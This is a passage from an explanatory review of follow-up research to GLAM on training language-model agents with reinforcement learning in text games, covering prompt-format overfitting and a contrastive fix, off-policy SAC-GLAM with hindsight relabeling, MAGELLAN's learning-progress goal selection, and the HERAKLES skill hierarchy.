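The training settings also differed. Imitation used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴, 500 times GLAM's, and went through the data once, whereas PPO goes through each batch four times. Carta and colleagues took the imitation rate from Flan-T5's original training and don't report trying others. Surprisingly, a student trained on 400,000 examples from a perfect teacher still fails more than a quarter of the time on the simplest task. One explanation, which favours GLAM, is that the bot never makes mistakes, so its record contains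 no examples of recovering from one, and a student that strays from the bot's path has nothing to imitate. Another is that better settings would have produced a better student, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

These results give only limited support to Romac's claim that functional grounding requires exploration. Both imitators scored far above the untrained model's 0.27 without acting during training, so a fixed record of another agent's behaviour was enough to teach much of the skill.

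## Follow-up work on prompt wording, past experience, goal choice and skills

The 2023 tests never varied the layout of the prompt. Aissi, Romac and colleagues changed it in *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments* (2024) and found that much of the trained models' success depended on the layout. Everyone on the GLAM team except Wolf worked on the paper, which appeared in 2025 in the *Findings* volume of the NAACL conference.

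### Prompt overfitting

Aissi and colleagues wrote four prompt formats with the same content: the allowed commands, the goal, the observation and the agent's inventory. The first format puts these on separate lines, and the second does the same in a different order. The third uses XML-like tags, and the fourth uses ordinary prose. An ideal agent would do equally well with all four. A trained agent shows *prompt overfitting* if it does significantly worse with some equivalent format than with the one it trained on.

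They trained several models with PPO and length-corrected action scoring, for 500,000 steps and with five seeds, in BabyAI-Text and in TWC-Medium, a text game about household tasks that takes more common sense and less exploration. The table shows the success rates that Romac reports in his thesis for the 780-million-parameter Flan-T5 in BabyAI-Text. The last column gives results with an added contrastive loss, explained below.

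| Format in the test | No training | Trained on plain lines | Trained on all four formats | Plain lines plus contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain lines | 0.39 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Reordered lines | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Tags | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Prose | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.87 |

Training on prompts written as plain lines doubled the success rate on prompts in that format. When the prompts used tags instead, the same model's success rate dropped by 32 percentage points, to only slightly above its level without training. In the household game, the success rate of the smallest Flan-T5 (78 million parameters) fell from 0.93 with plain lines to 0.59 with prose. Larger models, including LLaMA-7B, showed the same trend.

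Training on all four formats remedies this very well in this table, but it lowered one model's score in the household game. The 780-million-parameter model reached 0.98 there with plain lines when it trained on them alone, but 0.83 when it trained on all four.

Aissi and colleagues also compared the vectors that the models compute internally for each prompt, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. In the smallest Flan-T5, two different situations in the same format had a similarity of 0.99, while the same situation in two different formats had a similarity of 0.38. These similarities barely changed after training on plain lines, although the success rate with that format rose from 0.11 to 0.93. Training on all four formats didn't change them either, which suggests that the model learned to handle each format separately.

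The vectors differ much more by format than by content. The model can still distinguish two situations whose vectors have a similarity of 0.99, since it could hardly succeed in 93% of episodes otherwise.

The parts of the prompt that most influenced the choice of command also depended on the format. Before training, the smallest model relied mainly on the inventory when the lines were reordered, and on the list of commands when the prompt used plain lines or tags. After training on plain lines, it relied mainly on the goal in that format, but it still weighted the parts of the prompt differently in other formats.

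### The contrastive loss

To make the vectors depend more on content, Aissi and colleagues add a second objective to PPO's. The agent still acts using plain lines only. During the updates, the training program also writes the same goals and observations in the other formats, and the optimizer tries to reduce

max(d_same − d_other + 1, 0)

Here d_same is the squared distance between the vectors for one situation in two formats, and d_other is the squared distance between the vectors for that situation and a different one. If d_same is 3 and d_other is 1, the loss is 3, and the optimizer can reduce it by moving the vectors for the two wordings closer together or the vectors for the two situations further apart. The loss reaches zero once d_other exceeds d_same by at least 1. A weight α sets how much this term counts relative to the PPO loss.

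In the smallest Flan-T5, the contrastive loss raised the similarity between the same situation in two formats from 0.38 to 0.81 and lowered the similarity between different situations in one format from 0.99 to 0.91. The second figure is still slightly higher, but the gap shrank from 0.61 to 0.10.

The contrastive loss uses all four formats, so success with any of them doesn't show that the model can handle a new one. Aissi and colleagues tested this with a fifth format that had different section names, a different order and an extra tag. In the household game, the three main models scored 0.92, 0.86 and 0.76 on it after training with the contrastive loss, compared with 0.77, 0.80 and 0.66 after ordinary training on the four formats. The difference for the second model, the 780-million-parameter Flan-T5, is within the spread between runs. In BabyAI-Text, that model did slightly better with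 ordinary training on all four formats, so the contrastive loss doesn't always lead to more success in the game.

### Success without much knowledge

The contrastive loss made a bigger difference when the model had to answer questions about the household game. Some were multiple-choice questions about which object would be most useful for a task. For others, the model had to use a record of an episode to work out how many objects were in a certain place. The model was GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters.

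| Training | Success in the game, plain lines | Questions about tasks | Counting objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 0.487 | 0.088 |
| Plain lines | 0.80 | 0.490 | 0.134 |
| All four formats | 0.69 | 0.502 | 0.253 |
| Plain lines plus contrastive loss | 0.85 | 0.632 | 0.516 |

Ordinary training on plain lines more than quadrupled success in the game but raised accuracy on the task questions by less than half a percentage point. This suggests that high reward is not good evidence that a model has learned general facts about its environment. Romac calls the effects of ordinary training "shallow adaptations" tied to the wording seen in training.

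The result could also mean that training on plain lines did teach the model about the household, but the model couldn't use that knowledge to answer questions. A question is itself a new prompt format, and a model that can't cope with tags may not cope with questions either. In that case, the contrastive loss made the knowledge available outside the game. The experiment doesn't show whether the knowledge was missing or the model couldn't use it. Either way, the success rate alone would have given a misleading idea of what the model could do with its knowledge.

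Functional grounding includes prediction as well as control, but GLAM rewards only control. Romac's thesis also covers WorldLLM, the same group's method for improving a language model's predictions. In WorldLLM, the model writes theories about its environment in ordinary language and refines them using the results of curiosity-driven exploration.

### Learning from old and failed attempts

GLAM discards its transitions after each update because PPO is an *on-policy* algorithm, which needs data from the current policy or a very recent version of it. The advantage of a command depends on how the agent acts afterwards, so an estimate from an old policy may be wrong for the new one.

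SAC-GLAM, the 2024 follow-up that Gaven and colleagues developed, replaces PPO with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an *off-policy* algorithm that can reuse old data. The actor is the language model, which chooses commands as in GLAM. The critic is a small network on top of it that estimates Q, the future reward to expect after giving a certain command in a certain situation. In the basic version of SAC, the critic learns to match the target

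y = r + γ × average of [Q(next prompt, b) − α log π(b)]

where the average runs over the possible next commands b, weighted by how likely the current policy is to choose each. The logarithm adds a bonus for keeping the choice of commands varied, and α, unrelated to the weight in the contrastive loss, sets its size. The stored transition supplies only the reward r and the next prompt, and these stay valid however much the policy has changed since.

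Gaven and colleagues got the best results by adding up three recorded rewards before relying on the critic's estimate. This speeds up the critic's learning but brings back some dependence on the old policy, which chose the commands in between. A smaller store of past transitions limits this dependence because the oldest ones drop out sooner.

Off-policy learning also makes *hindsight relabeling* possible. Suppose the goal is to grow a green mouse and then a blue rose, but the agent only manages to water the rose and earns no reward. A program acting as a social partner reports that the agent has grown a blue rose, and the relevant part of the episode is stored a second time, with "grow blue rose" as the goal and a reward of 1. PPO can't use this record because the agent chose those commands with a different goal in its prompt, and it might have been very unlikely to choose them with the new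 one.

In SAC, the critic starts with random weights, so its first estimates are useless. Training on them could destroy the useful abilities of a pretrained language model, though it does little harm to an actor that also starts with random weights. Gaven and colleagues therefore begin with a warm-up period in which only the critic learns.

They also tried to make the critic learn faster. The best version shares the language model's weights, adjusts them during training, and takes the prompt and one command at a time as input. Like GLAM's scoring, this requires one pass through the model for each command.

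The test environment, Playground-Text, has 8,470 tasks that involve picking up objects or growing plants and animals. In 98% of them, the agent must complete two steps in the right order and is rewarded only at the end. Gaven and colleagues trained the 250-million-parameter version of Flan-T5 for 400,000 steps with four seeds. Without relabeling, SAC-GLAM learned more per step than GLAM with PPO but took more hours to train. Relabeling further increased how much it learned per step and cut its training time to match PPO's.

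Part of that last improvement comes from extra information, because the social partner tells the agent what it has achieved by accident and the PPO agent gets no such help. In a game, a program can easily recognize that a rose has grown, but such a program would be harder to build for an environment where nobody has listed the possible achievements.

### Choosing what to practise

In both GLAM and SAC-GLAM, the environment picks the goals at random. An *autotelic* agent instead generates or selects its own goals and learns to reach them. Oudeyer's work on curiosity suggests that the agent should practise the goals on which its *learning progress* is highest, because it gains little from a goal it has already mastered and nothing from one it can't reach at all.

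In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to goals written in ordinary language. Progress is hard to measure when there are so many goals. With 25,000 goals and 500,000 training episodes, an agent that chose at random would try each goal only about 20 times. Regularly testing the agent on every goal would take too many extra episodes. Experts could sort the goals into groups and track progress for each group, but they would need to know in advance which goals belong together.

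MAGELLAN trains a language model to predict the agent's success instead. The model reads a goal, including the scene in which the agent will start, and a small network on top of it outputs a probability of success, C(g). It learns from the outcomes of recent episodes. The program also keeps older versions of this predictor, so it can estimate absolute learning progress as

ALP(g) = |C_now(g) − C_earlier(g)|

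If the predicted success on "grow blue rose" has risen from 0.30 to 0.55, its absolute learning progress (ALP) is 0.25. A goal that stays at 0.98 has an ALP of 0, and so does an impossible goal that stays at 0. Because ALP is an absolute value, the agent also returns to goals it is forgetting. The agent picks some goals at random, a share that falls from 100% to 20% during training, and picks the rest in proportion to their ALP.

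The predictor can also learn about goals the agent hasn't tried, because practice with a blue rose changes the prediction for a red one. This depends on training the language model along with the small network. When Gaven and colleagues kept the language model's weights fixed, the results were poor.

They tested the method in Little-Zoo, a text world where the agent picks up objects and grows plants, herbivores and carnivores. These goals build on one another. For example, "grow lion" is impossible in a scene without water, because the lion depends on plants and plants need water. Of the 25,000 goals, 80% were impossible, 16% involved picking something up, and only 0.1% (about 25) involved growing a carnivore. The agent wasn't told which goals were impossible.

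After 500,000 episodes, with eight seeds, MAGELLAN was the only method without expert-defined groups to reach a 90% success rate in every category. One alternative chose goals at random, and the other tracked progress separately for each goal.

A method with expert-defined groups of goals learned faster than MAGELLAN. It had one group for each of the four kinds of possible goal and one for all the impossible goals, so 20% of its random picks were impossible goals, compared with 80% of MAGELLAN's. Another 20% were carnivore goals, compared with 0.1% of MAGELLAN's. The expert knowledge was essential, and Gaven and colleagues expected the method to fail completely if the groups mixed possible and impossible goals.

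They also compared predicted with actual success on goals that were not in the training set. MAGELLAN's predictions were off by 0.11 on average, close to the 0.09 for the method with expert groups. Tracking each goal separately gave an error of 0.53, because that method predicts zero success on any goal outside the training set. Both of the better methods did worse on goals involving carnivores, with errors of about 0.3.

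When Gaven and colleagues replaced all the goals in the middle of training, the result depended on the timing. If the agent was making progress on carnivore goals at that point, MAGELLAN extended its estimate of that progress to the new carnivore goals and kept up with the method that used expert-defined goal groups. If progress had stopped on all goals, the expert-group method found new goals to learn from sooner than MAGELLAN.

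That second case points to a general weakness of learning progress, which Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026) analyse mathematically in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*. An agent can't use past progress to distinguish between goals on which it has made none, even if one is within reach and another is hopeless. They also show that choosing the task with the most expected progress is optimal if all tasks matter equally, practice on one doesn't immediately affect the others, and practice doesn't change how much the agent can learn later. The last two conditions rarely hold, and they clearly don't in Little-Zoo, where an agent that can grow plants is much closer to growing a herbivore. MAGELLAN's predictor can detect that practice on one goal has improved performance on another, but the method doesn't credit the practised goal for that improvement.

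Pappalardo and colleagues ask a language model, before training starts, which tasks are likely to help with which others. In a test with 256 goals in Craftax, a game world with many crafting tasks, this helped most when the aim was to master one particular goal. When the aim was to master all 256, the benefit was modest for an agent limited to basic actions and larger for one that could use learned behaviours as subroutines.

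Romac's thesis adds a study in which language models use predictions of their own success to recognize when a task is beyond them and ask for outside help, rather than to choose goals.

### Building skills out of mastered goals

In all these methods, a large model chooses every small action, so a long task takes a lot of computation. HERAKLES, a 2025 project led by Carta, divides the work between two policies. A seven-billion-parameter language model reads a description of the scene and chooses a subgoal, such as "collect wood". A controller with about two million parameters then uses an image of the scene to carry out the individual movements.

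The controller learns from both its attempts at subgoals and complete episodes. Once the pair has made a wooden pickaxe in several stages, the controller practises the whole task by itself. The language model can then choose "make wood pickaxe" as a single action. A success predictor similar to MAGELLAN's limits the language model's options mostly to skills that the controller can perform in the current situation.

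The team tested HERAKLES in a simplified version of Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, without enemies or hunger. It has 17 goals, and many of them depend on earlier ones: collecting iron takes a stone pickaxe, which in turn takes wood, stone and a table. The Crafter score combines the success rates so that progress on hard goals counts for more:

score = exp(average of ln(1 + success rate in %)) − 1

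With only two goals, success rates of 100% and 0% would give a score of about 9, while 50% on both would give 50.

HERAKLES scored 39.1 after 250,000 steps, with five seeds. A language model that chose every basic action itself scored 23.6, and the best of the other methods, which also combines skills, scored 27.6. These absolute scores are uncertain because HERAKLES scored only about 15 after the same number of steps in a separate experiment by the team.

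The alternatives learned the easy goals faster and then stalled. However, the language model without a controller made a wooden pickaxe in 75% of attempts, compared with 47% for HERAKLES.

HERAKLES's clearest advantage was in repeating a skill. When the goal changed from collecting one piece of wood to collecting four, which none of the agents had practised, its success rate went from 92% to 91%, while that of the language model without a controller fell from 80% to 7%. When the goals used synonyms, such as "gather" for "collect", HERAKLES's score dropped by 16% and the best alternative's by 10%.

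HERAKLES also moves part of the grounding from the language model to a small controller that works from pixels. The controller learns how to reach a tree and chop it, and the language model learns which skills are useful and when. Late in training, the language model often just calls the skill with the same name as the goal. The model still gets only text, and the environment supplies the goals. In his defence slides, Romac names goal generation as a next step and suggests that MAGELLAN could guide a model that invents goals.
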